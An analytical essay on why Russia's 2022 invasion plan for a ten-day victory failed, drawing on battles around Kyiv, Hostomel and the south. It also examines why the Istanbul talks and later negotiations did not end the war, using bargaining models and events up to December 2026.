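4. The Russian army could defeat the Ukrainian army in battle.

Russian planners also estimated that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. They seem to have based this figure on the expected speed of the operation rather than on a study of Ukraine's reserves, since few people can join an army in ten days of shock. If the invasion slowed down, the estimate would be wrong too. In Kyiv alone, the army and police handed out a reported 25,000 rifles, according to the Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv*, by the former American officers Liam Collins and John Spencer.

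Many Ukrainian soldiers left the military after 2014 because pay was low and contracts were short. This left units without enough specialists, but it also enlarged the reserves, since a large number of civilians now had military training. Low pay and high turnover are hard to keep secret, so Russia could probably have learned of this strength before it attacked.

### Four good odds and no fallback plan

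Each assumption had some support. Western governments had done little after Russia took Crimea, the FSB's surveys had found widespread distrust of politicians, and Russia had the larger army. But the plan needed all four assumptions to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 80% chance of holding. The chance of all four holding would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each assumption would have to be about 95% certain. A planner who checks assumptions one at a time can easily miss this, because each one looks likely to hold.

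The plan's real assumptions were linked. If Ukrainians proved willing to fight, their army would be harder to beat, collaborators would keep quiet, cutting off the heating would subdue few people, and the war would last long enough for foreign weapons to arrive. Such links raise the chance that all the assumptions hold, up to a limit of 80% in the example, but they also mean that one wrong assumption can make the others fail.

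Zabrodskyi and colleagues conclude that the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society mattered much less than the lack of a fallback plan. They found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong. The orders contained no alternative course of action and no points at which commanders would decide whether to change course. The example helps explain this judgement. If the FSB were certain to be right about both the pro-Russian minority and the apathetic majority, the chance of success would rise from 41% to 64%. If instead the FSB were no better informed but the army had a fallback that would work half the time when the main plan failed, the chance would rise to about 70%.

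The captured orders went to units in the field, so they would not show a fallback plan that existed only in Moscow. The fact that Russian commanders improvised for weeks after the third day is better evidence that there was no such plan. A real fallback would also have required more supplies, more troops and probably a mobilisation, which would have warned Ukraine and shown Russians that their government feared a long war. The FSB's mistake and the missing fallback are therefore hard to separate, since people who expected Ukraine to collapse saw little reason to prepare a fallback.

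Secrecy made it less likely that anyone would point out the problem. A very small group drew up the plan, and even deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of it only days before the invasion. Officers who contributed technical judgements often did not know what their work was for. An officer who calculates how many men it takes to hold a bridge cannot object that the army is attacking on too many fronts if he does not know about the others.

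### What Ukraine expected

Ukraine's command also misjudged the invasion. Until days before it, Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia would most likely spend months destabilising the country and then attack the Donbas in early summer. Its worst case was a heavy offensive in the Donbas in late February. Western governments warned that Kyiv would be the main target. Areh (2026) writes in *On the Front Lines of Kyiv* that CIA director William Burns secretly visited Zelensky in mid-January and reportedly told him that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, outside the capital, and fly in troops. Areh, a war correspondent for Slovenian television, interviewed 37 people about the battle there but had no access to Russian sources.

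Ukrainian analysts had reasons to doubt the warnings. They judged that the Russian force north of Kyiv was too small to surround and take the city, so they read it as a feint to draw troops away from the Donbas. Intercepted messages also showed that the soldiers in Belarus, whom nobody had told about the invasion, did not think they were going to war.

Ukraine therefore kept more than ten brigades, about half of its manoeuvre forces, in the Donbas, and left one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades for Kyiv. It had no major units on the road from Belarus or on the way out of Crimea. Its defence plan required them on the Crimean route, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues wrote in late 2022 that their absence was under investigation. Ukraine's generals intended to hold in the Donbas for six weeks while the country mobilised. The government had not mobilised earlier because doing so would have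 hurt the economy, and Russia could have kept up the threat for a long time without attacking. It had set up the Territorial Defence Forces, a reserve of local volunteers, as a unified body only in January.

Some of Ukraine's late decisions mattered a great deal. It began to move munitions out of its main depots a week before the attack and dispersed aircraft and air defences in the last hours. In the first 48 hours, Russian missiles and aircraft attacked about 75% of the fixed air-defence sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones. The Ukrainian command ordered troops towards Kyiv about seven hours before the invasion, too late for many to reach their positions. One battalion was still at its base south of the city when the war began, and the truck carrying one company's weapons broke down and arrived around midnight.

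Russian secrecy surprised Russia's own soldiers as well as Ukraine's generals. Most Russian units received their orders about 24 hours ahead of the invasion and set off short of ammunition, fuel, food and radio connections. Some of their maps were so old that whole towns were missing, and many soldiers drove into Ukrainian towns with their weapons unloaded. Ukrainian platoons, by contrast, had spent years opposite Russian positions in the Donbas, planning what they would do if the war grew.

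### Hostomel

Russia wanted to control Kyiv within three or four days, according to Collins, Kofman and Spencer (2023), in *The Battle of Hostomel Airport*. Hostomel airport lies about twelve miles from the city centre and has a runway long enough for the largest transport aircraft. The plan was for helicopter troops to capture it and for aircraft to fly in reinforcements, who would join agents already in the city before the government could organise resistance. Moscow had often begun an intervention by seizing an airfield, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Crimea in 2014. Collins and colleagues also compare the plan with the first assault on Grozny, the Chechen capital, which went badly in 1994.

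On the morning of 24 February, 34 helicopters set out from Belarus with 200 to 300 airborne soldiers. About 200 Ukrainians held the airfield. Most were conscripts and rear-area staff, because their brigade's combat troops had left for the Donbas. A local commander estimated that fewer than 20 of them had seen combat. Ukrainian investigators say that the airport's managers had refused to let the National Guard prepare defences. But soldiers had parked trucks on the runway before dawn. Early in the fight, a conscript shot down an attack helicopter with a shoulder-fired missile, which persuaded the others that they could fight the Russians. They held out for about two hours, until their ammunition ran low, and Russia lost six or seven helicopters.

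The Russians held the airfield by one in the afternoon, but commanders called off the mission to fly in reinforcements after the transport aircraft had left Pskov in north-western Russia. Collins and colleagues put this force at about 1,000 soldiers on 18 aircraft, while the Modern War Institute study, which Collins and Spencer also wrote, gives up to 4,000 on 41. It is unclear why the aircraft turned back. Ukrainian shelling may have made the runway unusable, or the Russians may have feared losing the aircraft. Ukrainian troops retook the airfield that evening, and Ukrainian artillery and aircraft cratered the runway as the troops withdrew. A Russian armoured column took the airport the next morning, but transport aircraft could not land there.

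Russian strikes and jamming opened a corridor through the air defences, and most of the helicopters got through. But the operation also needed a quick capture of the airfield, a usable runway and a ground column that arrived the same day, and Russia got none of them.

### The roads to Kyiv

The columns from Belarus had about 80 miles to drive. They had orders to travel in road formation rather than battle order and to bypass any resistance. Units that had no time to coordinate crowded onto the same roads and blocked junctions. Most carried supplies for three or four days, because they expected to be in Kyiv by then.

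Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that Russia outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to 1 on the route from Belarus, but such ratios depend on who counts as a defender. The Modern War Institute study estimates that about 50,000 Russians attacked Kyiv from both sides of the Dnieper and that 3,000 to 5,000 regular soldiers defended it, a ratio of between 10 to 1 and 17 to 1. The highest estimate of all defenders, including volunteers and territorial units, is 18,000, which puts the ratio below the three to one that attackers need by the usual rule of thumb. The volunteers were badly armed and disorganised at first, so the higher ratios describe the opening days better. But Ukraine added fighters every day that the Russian columns were stalled, and tens of thousands of civilians probably took up arms around Kyiv eventually.

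Russia's advantage in numbers also mattered less on narrow roads, where only the head of a column can fight. On 27 February a Russian column drove into Bucha, a town north-west of Kyiv, towards the only bridge still standing over a small river. A Ukrainian soldier hit the first vehicle with an anti-tank missile, and a volunteer hit the last with a rocket-propelled grenade. The vehicles in between were trapped, and Ukrainian artillery destroyed them within about twenty minutes. The Ukrainians counted about fifty wrecks. On 9 March they ambushed a tank column near Brovary, east of the city, in the same way, but many of the tanks escaped because the road had four lanes.

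Press coverage gave much of the credit for such victories to Western anti-tank missiles. Zabrodskyi and his co-authors argue that Ukraine had too few of them to destroy the Russian force. Its troops used them mainly to halt or slow the columns, and the massed guns of two artillery brigades did most of the destruction. Ukraine had the largest artillery force in Europe after Russia's, with 1,176 guns to Russia's 2,433, and kept up with Russian fire for about six weeks. Civilians helped find targets. One elderly woman telephoned an acquaintance in Kyiv about a Russian fuel and ammunition point across the street from her house. Her message reached the artillery, which destroyed the site.

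Within a week Ukraine had also assembled a new force near the capital. It sent many of its special forces there, formed battalions of reservists, and put the cadets and teachers of its military academies into the infantry. A company defending the village of Moshchun, on the Irpin river, had fewer than thirty soldiers when it deployed and seventy a day later.

The Irpin River became the main obstacle, although it was only ten to twenty metres wide and engineers could easily bridge it with pontoons. On the second day of the war, a Kyiv businessman who organised off-road races in the area showed General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commanded the city's defence, what would happen if Ukraine blew up a dam downstream. Syrskyi approved the demolition, and the businessman's team carried nearly a ton of explosives to the dam in two civilian cars. In places the river spread to more than 400 metres. A closed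 sluice gate kept the water from reaching the village of Moshchun, so the Russians kept building pontoon bridges there, which Ukrainian artillery destroyed. On 7 or 8 March, army engineers blew a larger hole in the dam. The Russians attacked Moshchun in strength on 11 March and took most of it over the following week, but by then the water was rising behind them. The last of them had left by 21 March.

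Russian commanders knew by the third day that the plan had gone badly wrong. The air force began to change its tactics at once, partly because it flew from inside Russia, away from the confusion. The navy never carried out a planned landing near Odesa. The army around Kyiv needed about a month to adapt. Many of its commanders did not know where their units were, and nobody had given the units a new aim, so they repeated failed attacks along the same routes. By the time the general in charge had a clear picture, his only options were to cut the roads west of Kyiv or withdraw. His troops tried to cut them and suffered huge losses. On 29 March Russia announced that it would scale back its attack, and by 6 April its soldiers had left the Kyiv region.

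The military historian Frederick Kagan, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), said he knew of no other case in which a major power invaded at a time of its own choosing and failed so utterly. The first month of the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 comes close.

### The south, and three explanations of the failure

The invasion went much better in the south. Russian troops from Crimea took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting, and Russian strikes destroyed or suppressed most of the air defences along that part of the coast. The troops met serious resistance only at Mykolaiv, on the way to Odesa. They followed their orders to bypass the city, spread out to its north and gave the Ukrainians time to raise more units. Zabrodskyi and his co-authors conclude that Russia could gain control of territory by moving quickly, even without popular support. They also think the whole plan could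 have succeeded if Russia had carried it out competently.

Accounts of the failure differ on whether the main cause was the plan, the army or Ukrainian resistance. Comparing four places helps to separate these causes.

| Place | What Russian troops expected | Ukrainian forces in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol and Kherson | Little fighting | No major units | Quick capture |
| Kyiv | Little fighting | One brigade, strong artillery, special forces, volunteers | Withdrawal by early April |
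| Kharkiv | Little fighting | Troops stationed around the city | Heavy Russian losses, no capture |
| Mariupol | Hard fighting | An encircled garrison | Capture after a long siege |

Russia's successes in the south show how much the outcome depended on Ukrainian resistance. Russian units with similar orders captured cities where Ukraine had few troops and failed where it had more. Russian special forces drove into Kharkiv in light vehicles and were surrounded. When offered the chance to surrender, they replied that the Ukrainians would soon surrender instead, and the defenders destroyed them. The Modern War Institute study concludes that Kyiv would very likely have fallen without its civilian volunteers.

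The fighting in Mariupol suggests that the plan was at fault for the Russian failure outside Kyiv. Russian commanders expected a fierce defence in Mariupol, told their troops that the aim was to take the city, and surrounded it properly. Their first attacks were clumsy and brought heavy losses, but they soon formed assault groups of tanks and infantry and broke the defence into pockets. The same army that had stalled outside Kyiv was able to adapt once its troops knew what they were trying to do.

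But the siege also shows that even a better plan could have achieved little in ten days. Mariupol was far smaller than Kyiv and lay deep behind Russian lines, yet it held out for weeks. Russia could have won quickly only if Ukraine had hardly fought, so planners who expected serious resistance would have had to plan for a long war.

Others put more weight on the army's long-standing defects. *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, lists failed reforms, the army's trouble attracting talented young people, and Putin's monopoly of control over the armed forces, which drove out critics. The army had fought weak opponents in Georgia, Crimea and Syria, so those wars did not show how it would do against a determined one. Russian battalions often went to war at 65 to 70% of their full strength, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's War in Ukraine*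 (2023). Russia fought with battalion tactical groups, which mixed infantry, tanks and artillery, and about half the men in them had barely met. In April 2022 one such group in eastern Ukraine had about 400 soldiers and six tanks, while another nearby had about 800 soldiers and fourteen tanks. Senior commanders gave them tasks as if they were equally strong.

These weaknesses do not explain why Russian soldiers arrived with unloaded weapons, but they may help explain why Russia planned a short war at all. *Not Built for Purpose* (Kofman and Lee, 2022) argues that Russia had built an army for short, sharp wars, and that this army could not sustain a major war at peacetime strength and was especially short of infantry. Without mobilisation, such an army could win only quickly, so the planners had a practical reason to believe in a quick victory, apart from what the FSB told them.

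Chance played a part as well. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent, *Russia's failure to take Kyiv was pure luck* (2024), calls the loss of the airfield on the first afternoon the moment of greatest danger for the Ukrainian state. According to a Modern War Institute analysis, Russian forces would very likely have reached central Kyiv in the opening days if they had taken the airport faster or their columns had not slowed down. "Pure luck" is too strong, because the conscripts were already in position and the aircraft had already moved. But the plan may have been a bad bet even if it failed narrowly, because even with troops in central Kyiv, Russia would have needed the government to fall and the army elsewhere to stop fighting.

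### The "special military operation"

In *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022), Roger McDermott and Charles Bartles trace the failure partly to Putin's name for the invasion, "special military operation". They argue that the name, which most people outside Russia took for a euphemism, mattered to Russian officers, whose theory ranks military conflicts by scale, from armed conflict through local and regional war to large-scale war. For the opening of a war, the army had worked out a method of massed air and missile strikes, jamming and cyberattacks to destroy the enemy's air defences and command. A special military operation ranks below war, so the General Staff did not apply the method. McDermott and Bartles blame political leaders, not the military planners, because political leaders chose the category.

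The Russian army normally advances behind heavy artillery fire, but in February 2022 it mostly did not. The label would explain this, but the evidence that it was the cause is thin. The term had no agreed definition when the invasion began. The two definitions that McDermott and Bartles examine come from retired colonels who wrote in March and July 2022, when Russians were already looking for a meaning that fitted events. Russia also opened the war with a large campaign of strikes. The campaign's worst faults were old target lists and a habit of assuming that every strike had succeeded, and a different label would not have corrected them.

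McDermott and Bartles also quote a 2017 Russian textbook on local wars, which undercuts their case. According to the textbook, a single successful operation may decide such a war, with 10 to 15 days of active fighting. The ten-day plan therefore resembled what officers had learned to expect of smaller wars. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion*, by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, makes a similar point about the generals. For decades Russian military writers had claimed that subversion and precision missiles could paralyse a state before ground troops had much to do. Generals who believed this would have agreed with the plan and had no doubts to hide from Putin. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal offer this as a possible explanation alongside the political leadership's failings.

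The argument about the label is stronger when it concerns manpower. In a later report, summarised by the National Security Journal in 2025, McDermott called the operation a political fiction that denied the army the legal basis and mobilisation a large war needs. According to War on the Rocks, Russia had filled its battalion groups with contract soldiers because sending conscripts was politically risky except in a declared war, and it had no system for replacing losses in those groups. By refusing to call the invasion a war, Putin limited himself to a peacetime army, which was tolerable for ten days but short of infantry within weeks.

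### Did so small a force mean limited aims?

John Mearsheimer, who with Sebastian Rosato defended Putin's decision as rational, argues that Russia failed to conquer Ukraine because its military "did not attempt to conquer all of Ukraine" (quoted in Russia Matters, *What's Missing from Mearsheimer's Analysis of the Ukraine War*). He points to the size of the force, about 190,000 men for a country of more than 40 million people. In November 2022 he told an interviewer that there was no evidence that Putin had imperial ambitions before the war. He said such evidence would have to include a statement by Putin that it was desirable to conquer Ukraine and incorporate it into Russia. The New Statesman (2023) found this claim bizarre, since Putin had announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions two months before the interview.

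The argument has some merit. An army of that size could not have garrisoned the whole country against resistance, and the captured orders did not require it to. The orders assigned ground troops to the regions east of the Dnieper and to Kyiv, Kherson, Mykolaiv and Odesa, and the plan relied on cutting off electricity, water and money to subdue regions that resisted.

But the size of a force depends on the resistance a government expects as well as on its aims. A government that wants a little territory and expects a hard fight may send as many troops as one that wants a whole country and expects it to collapse. Ukraine's analysts made Mearsheimer's inference before the war. They saw too few Russians north of Kyiv to take the city and concluded that Russia did not mean to take it, so Ukraine left the road from Belarus almost undefended. The analysts had judged the force by the resistance they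 knew Ukraine would offer, but Russia had planned for the weaker resistance it expected.

The orders are better evidence of the aim. They made Kyiv the main effort and accompanied plans to kill Ukraine's executive leaders, capture parliament and use it to ban resistance across the country. By controlling the government, Russia could hope to rule western Ukraine without occupying it at first. In *Origins of the War In Ukraine*, a 2026 transcript from the media organisation acTVism, a speaker distinguishes a strategy of limited aims, in which a state seizes part of its neighbour's territory, from a blitzkrieg, which seeks a quick and decisive victory. By that distinction, the attack on Kyiv was a blitzkrieg.

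Russia's actions are harder to discount than the captured orders, which some readers might distrust because they come from Ukrainian sources. Russia sent some of its best airborne troops to an airport outside the capital, with thousands more behind them according to the larger estimate, and kept trying to reach the city for a month. After the withdrawal, a Russian general described the coming offensive in the Donbas and the south as the second phase of the operation, although the captured orders had provided for only one phase.

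## Why the war did not end in 2022

By early April 2022 Russia had lost the battle for Kyiv, and each government knew far more about the other's army than it had in February. The war could have ended then. Stalin's first attack on Finland went almost as badly, and he made peace within four months. The defeat outside Kyiv explains why Russia did not win in ten days, but it does not explain why the fighting went on for years.

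### What battles teach

If governments fight partly because each hides its strength, as Fearon argued, then fighting should gradually remove that cause. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, turned this idea into a formal model. Two states dispute a prize and take turns making offers. Whenever one rejects an offer, they fight a damaging battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives, and a state that loses them all loses the whole prize. One state does not know its chance of winning a battle, but it can learn from the results of battles, which nobody can fake but which depend partly on luck, and from what the other side offers and refuses. A weak state can pretend to be strong by refusing an offer, but then it has to fight another battle, and it cannot sustain many.

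Battles can quickly change a government's belief about its enemy. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its enemy is weak and a 10% chance that it is strong. The government would win four in five battles against a weak enemy, but only two in five against a strong one. After two defeats in a row, it should think the two possibilities equally likely. After a third, it should be 75% sure that the enemy is strong.

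Slantchev's principle of convergence holds that fighting stops being useful once both sides have learned enough from it to agree on how likely each outcome is. They can then settle, even if neither has been beaten and they do not agree on who would win in the end. The model also predicts that early defeats for the less informed side shorten a war, because that side cuts its demands sooner. Russia was the less informed side and lost its first campaign, so under this model one would expect a fairly short war.

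Slantchev notes that a war might not be short because of the commitment problem, which his model leaves out. This problem can arise when a settlement requires a state to give up something its strength depends on, and it came up almost at once in the talks between Russia and Ukraine.

### The Istanbul talks

At first Russia behaved much as the model predicts. The fullest account of the negotiations is *A Hidden History of Diplomacy That Came Up Short*, which Samuel Charap, a political scientist at RAND, and the historian Sergey Radchenko published in Foreign Affairs in April 2024. They had copies of the drafts and interviewed several participants. When the delegations first met, in Belarus on 28 February, Russia's terms amounted to Ukrainian surrender. Russia asked for less as its army got into trouble. On 29 March, in Istanbul, the two sides announced that they had agreed on a communiqué,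 written mostly by the Ukrainians, as the framework for a treaty.

Under the communiqué, Ukraine would become permanently neutral, with no nuclear weapons or foreign bases. It could join the European Union, and Russia would help it do so. The two countries would try to settle Crimea's status peacefully over the next ten to fifteen years, although Moscow had refused to discuss it since 2014. In less than five weeks, Russia had gone from trying to replace Ukraine's government to provisionally accepting a text like this.

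In return, Ukraine wanted other states to promise to defend it. It had signed a weaker agreement, the Budapest Memorandum, in 1994, when it gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil. Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to attack, but if one of them did, the others were required only to call a meeting of the UN Security Council. Under the communiqué, if someone attacked Ukraine, the guarantors would have to help by closing the airspace, sending weapons or fighting themselves. Possible guarantors included the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia itself. Kyiv reasoned that Moscow would not invade again if it accepted that doing so would mean war with the United States.

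Charap and Radchenko compared drafts of the treaty from 12 and 15 April. In the later draft, Russia added a condition that the guarantors could act only if all of them agreed, which would have let Russia, itself a guarantor, veto Ukraine's defence against a Russian attack. Ukraine rejected the condition. The two sides were also far apart on how large an army Ukraine could keep.

| Issue in the draft of 15 April 2022 | Ukraine's position | Russia's position |
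|---|---|---|
| Who decides to help after an attack | Each guarantor for itself | All guarantors together, including Russia |
| Peacetime army | 250,000 people | 85,000 people |
| Tanks | 800 | 342 |
| Maximum missile range | 280 km | 40 km |

Russia also wanted Ukraine to repeal or amend six laws, most of them about the Soviet past. The negotiators had left borders and territory for Putin and Zelensky to settle at a summit. The draft still included a plan to sign within two weeks, but by the end of May the talks had broken off.

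### Why the guarantee mattered so much

The figures for the army affected whether Ukraine could trust the rest of the treaty. As in the earlier example, suppose control of Ukraine is worth 1 to each side. Suppose also that both now agree that each has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.15 from more fighting. Fighting on is then worth 0.35 to each, so a treaty that gives Ukraine 0.6 and Russia 0.4 is better for both.

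Suppose the treaty also cuts Ukraine's army so far that Russia would have an 80% chance of winning a second war. Fighting that war would be worth only 0.05 to Ukraine, so Russia could later demand nearly everything. Ukraine should sign only if it thinks Russia is at least 55% likely to keep its word. If Ukraine could keep a larger army, so that Russia's chance of winning a second war rose only to 55%, it could sign even if it thought Russia was just 17% likely to keep its word. A guarantee that other states would honour would have a similar effect. In April 2022, few Ukrainians had reason to think Russia was more likely than not to keep a promise.

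In this example, the deal could fail even though the two sides disagreed about almost nothing. Russia had a similar fear. Charap and Radchenko write in *Why Peace Talks Fail in Ukraine* (2025) that Moscow worries that a well-armed Ukraine would try to retake occupied land, and that a later American president could reopen the question of NATO membership. They regard these fears as the main issue and territory as secondary. Charap and Shapiro describe the same problem for a ceasefire in *Breaking the Logjam* (2024), since each side fears that the other would use a pause to rest and refit.

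Only countries that had not taken part in the negotiations could have provided the guarantee. A former American official told Charap and Radchenko that Ukraine consulted Washington only after issuing the communiqué, which would have obliged the United States to fight Russia if Russia invaded again. Western governments had refused to give Ukraine such a promise before the war, and they were no more willing after Russia had shown it would attack. Naftali Bennett, the Israeli prime minister, who was mediating, says he compared Zelensky's hope of getting a guarantee to buying the Brooklyn Bridge from a stranger.

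### How close they came

Putin says that Ukraine had a deal and that the West made it walk away. He often cites Davyd Arakhamia, who led the Ukrainian delegation and said in 2023 that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, came to Kyiv after the Istanbul talks and told the Ukrainians to sign nothing and keep fighting. Charap and Radchenko call the claim that the West forced Ukraine out baseless, though they think the West's lack of interest in the talks and its offers of weapons affected Zelensky's choice. They argue that the two sides almost finished an agreement but were stopped by the guarantee, Ukraine's growing confidence, the Russian atrocities in Bucha and Irpin, and an attempt to settle the security of the whole region before arranging a ceasefire. They treat the atrocities as secondary because work on the treaty sped up in the weeks after journalists reported them.

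Others take stronger positions on whether the talks could have ended the war. The Nation (2024) argued that they could have. EurAsian Times' *Firmly Rejected In 2022, Ukraine Heads Back To Istanbul Communiqué-Like Peace Deal* reports that Daniel Szeligowski of the Polish Institute of International Affairs calls the idea that the sides were close to a deal "simply false". It also argues that a neutral Ukraine with a weak army could not have defended itself against another attack. *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, rejects the premise of the talks. It argues that a skilled diplomat might find a compromise if Russia were fighting over land or NATO, but that Russia's reasons lie deeper.

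The drafts give the critics considerable support. The negotiators had not agreed on any of the main terms of the peace: who would defend Ukraine, how large an army it could keep and where its border ran. A date for signing shows that they were in a hurry. But the critics have trouble explaining why a government that only wanted to subjugate Ukraine would discuss Crimea or accept Ukrainian membership of the European Union, even provisionally. Oleksandr Chalyi, a Ukrainian negotiator, thought that Putin had recognised his mistake within a week and was trying to get out. The two sides were probably close on neutrality but still far from a treaty that Ukraine could rely on.

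Ukraine's confidence was the other large obstacle, and it came from the same battle that had made Russia more modest. By late April Kyiv was demanding that Russia leave the Donbas before any treaty. On 2 May Oleksii Danilov, the head of its security council, said that Ukraine could accept only Russia's capitulation. In the earlier example, Russia put its own chance of winning at 0.8 and Ukraine put Russia's chance at 0.5. Suppose the battle for Kyiv lowered these estimates to 0.5 and 0.3. The two sides now disagree less, but the difference is still 0.2. If each side loses 0.01 for every month of war, a deal becomes possible only when both expect at least ten more months of fighting, so a government that hopes to win by the autumn will prefer to wait.

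### Annexation, new armies and Western weapons

In September 2022 Ukraine broke through in the Kharkiv region and recaptured a large area within days. Despite this new evidence of Russian weakness, Putin announced a draft on 21 September and increased his demands. On 30 September he declared Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson part of Russia, though his army did not fully control any of the four and withdrew from the city of Kherson six weeks later. Zelensky signed a decree ruling out talks with Putin.

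The annexations came months after the Istanbul talks failed, so they did not cause that failure, but they made later talks harder. Russia's constitution has forbidden the surrender of territory since 2020, and a Russian offer to stop at the front line now means giving up annexed land that Putin has called Russian forever. The constitutional ban is a weaker obstacle than Putin's public claim, because he arranged the 2020 amendments and could arrange others.

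Mobilisation probably mattered more. Ukraine called up its reservists on the first day of the war, and in May Zelensky said that 700,000 people were defending the country. Russia's September draft filled the gaps in its lines. In Slantchev's model, the chance of winning a battle stays the same throughout the war, so each battle adds to what both sides know. He points out that a state that becomes stronger during the war will demand more and reject terms it might have accepted earlier. By the end of 2022, the spring's battles were evidence about two armies that had since largely changed, and each side could expect its new army to do better.

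Western weapons had a similar effect. The Russian retreat reopened the roads to Kyiv, and deliveries grew quickly. They made Ukraine stronger, but how many weapons it would get the following year depended on politics in Washington and in European capitals. Ukraine could hope for more, Russia could hope that its opponents would tire, and no battle could settle who was right. In 2025 Charap and Radchenko wrote that Russia would put more effort into fighting as long as it thought Donald Trump would eventually abandon Ukraine. They proposed that the United States supply enough to prevent a Russian victory but not enough to restore Ukraine's borders, so that both sides would come to prefer talking.

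The war would probably have been shorter without Western weapons, because Ukraine might have lost. The weapons let Ukraine refuse terms it thought would lead to another invasion, but that does not make them the reason the two sides failed to agree.

### Leaders who fear the end of a war

The political scientist Hein Goemans described another obstacle in *War and Punishment* (2000), a study centred on how the First World War ended. A settlement may be good for a country and disastrous for the leader who signs it. Goemans argued that the danger to the leader depends on the regime. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose little more than office, and a dictator with a strong police force can survive a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes in between, who repress some groups and have to keep others content, risk prison, exile or death even after a small loss, so they have little to lose by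 fighting on in the hope of winning.

The theory fits Putin less well than people often assume. His regime was already very repressive in 2022 and became more so, and by Goemans's reasoning this should have allowed him to accept a modest loss. He also controlled television and could have presented a neutral Ukraine as a success. Charap and Radchenko suggest that Russia may have demanded changes to Ukraine's history laws so that he could claim to have achieved "denazification". In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his fighters towards Moscow, which showed that Putin could face armed opposition at home. But Prigozhin's quarrel was with the generals running the war, so his mutiny is poor evidence that peace would have been more dangerous to Putin than continuing the war.

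Zelensky had less room to compromise than Putin. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 82% of Ukrainians opposed giving up any territory in May 2022, even if the war lasted longer as a result, and 87% did by September. An elected president could hardly have given up land against such majorities, though it is not clear that Zelensky wanted to. Fear for their own positions may have made both men slower to compromise, but it explains less than the lack of a guarantee and the new armies.

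### One more season

Throughout the war, people on all sides have kept expecting it to end soon. In May 2022 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told Sky News that the turning point would come in August and that most of the fighting would be over by the end of the year. That autumn, after the breakthrough near Kharkiv, some Western commentators expected the Russian army to collapse. Ben Hodges, a former commander of American forces in Europe, thought Ukraine could retake Crimea by the summer of 2023. But in October Charap (2022) wrote in *Planning Now for a Negotiated Outcome in Ukraine* that the terms proposed by Ukraine's partners read like conditions for a Russian surrender, which he considered improbable. He warned that pursuing that outcome without preparing for talks could prolong the war indefinitely.

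Ukraine also planned its 2023 offensive on a short timetable. New brigades with Western equipment were to break through the Russian lines in the south, take Tokmak and Melitopol, and reach the Sea of Azov, cutting the land route from Russia to Crimea. *The Washington Post* later reported that war games held with American and British officers had suggested that this could take 60 to 90 days in the best case. The attack began in early June and ran into minefields. Ukrainian troops took the village of Robotyne in late August but got little further and never reached Tokmak. In November *The Economist* put the advance at 17 kilometres in five months. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, told the magazine that he had been wrong to think that heavy losses would stop Russia.

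RUSI's researchers blamed the preparations more than the soldiers. Western governments had decided late to send the armoured vehicles, so the new brigades had only a few months to train with them. Russia used the same months to dig in and laid some minefields 500 metres deep, about four times the depth its doctrine prescribed. Inexperienced Ukrainian staffs struggled to coordinate large attacks. These problems made a breakthrough less likely. The planners, unlike the Russians in 2022, knew that the enemy would fight, and they could also have seen from these problems that 60 to 90 days was optimistic.

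Donald Trump made the shortest forecast of all in May 2023, when he said as a candidate that he would settle the war within 24 hours if he became president. Shortly before he took office in January 2025, his envoy Keith Kellogg spoke of 100 days, and Trump later said he had meant the 24 hours figuratively. In spring 2025, Zelensky accepted an American proposal for an unconditional 30-day ceasefire, but Putin rejected it. Two smaller deals, on energy sites and shipping, also failed, according to Charap and Radchenko. After the Alaska summit in August, a speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that no American president could end the war alone unless he was willing to abandon Ukraine. The speaker added that the Russians were again suggesting the war could end quickly if Ukraine surrendered.

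These forecasts probably helped to prolong the war. A government that expects the next offensive or the next American president to decide the war has less reason to settle now, and it can reason the same way again the following year. Nobody can observe how much such hopes influenced decisions in Moscow or Kyiv, and officials have reason to sound hopeful in public whatever they believe.

### The war and the talks in December 2026

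In November 2026 Arakhamia still hoped for a deal before the New Year. On 7 December the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that no further round of three-way talks was planned before the end of the year, though he thought it too early to call the process stalled. Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports that the November meeting in Abu Dhabi produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees.

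Western officials doubt both the Russians and the mediators. Britain and France accused Russia on 4 December of "blatant stalling tactics". The American senator Chris Coons left a closed briefing with the impression that Trump's envoys had no plan, Fenbert reports. According to *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026), European governments have drawn up a format for talks with separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security. A "snapback" would restore sanctions if Russia broke the deal. It is another attempt to solve the problem that stalled the Istanbul talks, and it requires less of the guarantors than a promise to fight.

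Russia's offensive of spring and summer 2026 largely failed, and drones have made the ground on both sides of the front so deadly that neither army can easily mass troops there, according to *Russlands framrykking i Ukraina har bremset opp*, a Norwegian wire report in Teknisk Ukeblad. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russia lost more ground than it gained in October, for the second month in a row, according to Cole (2026), *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*.

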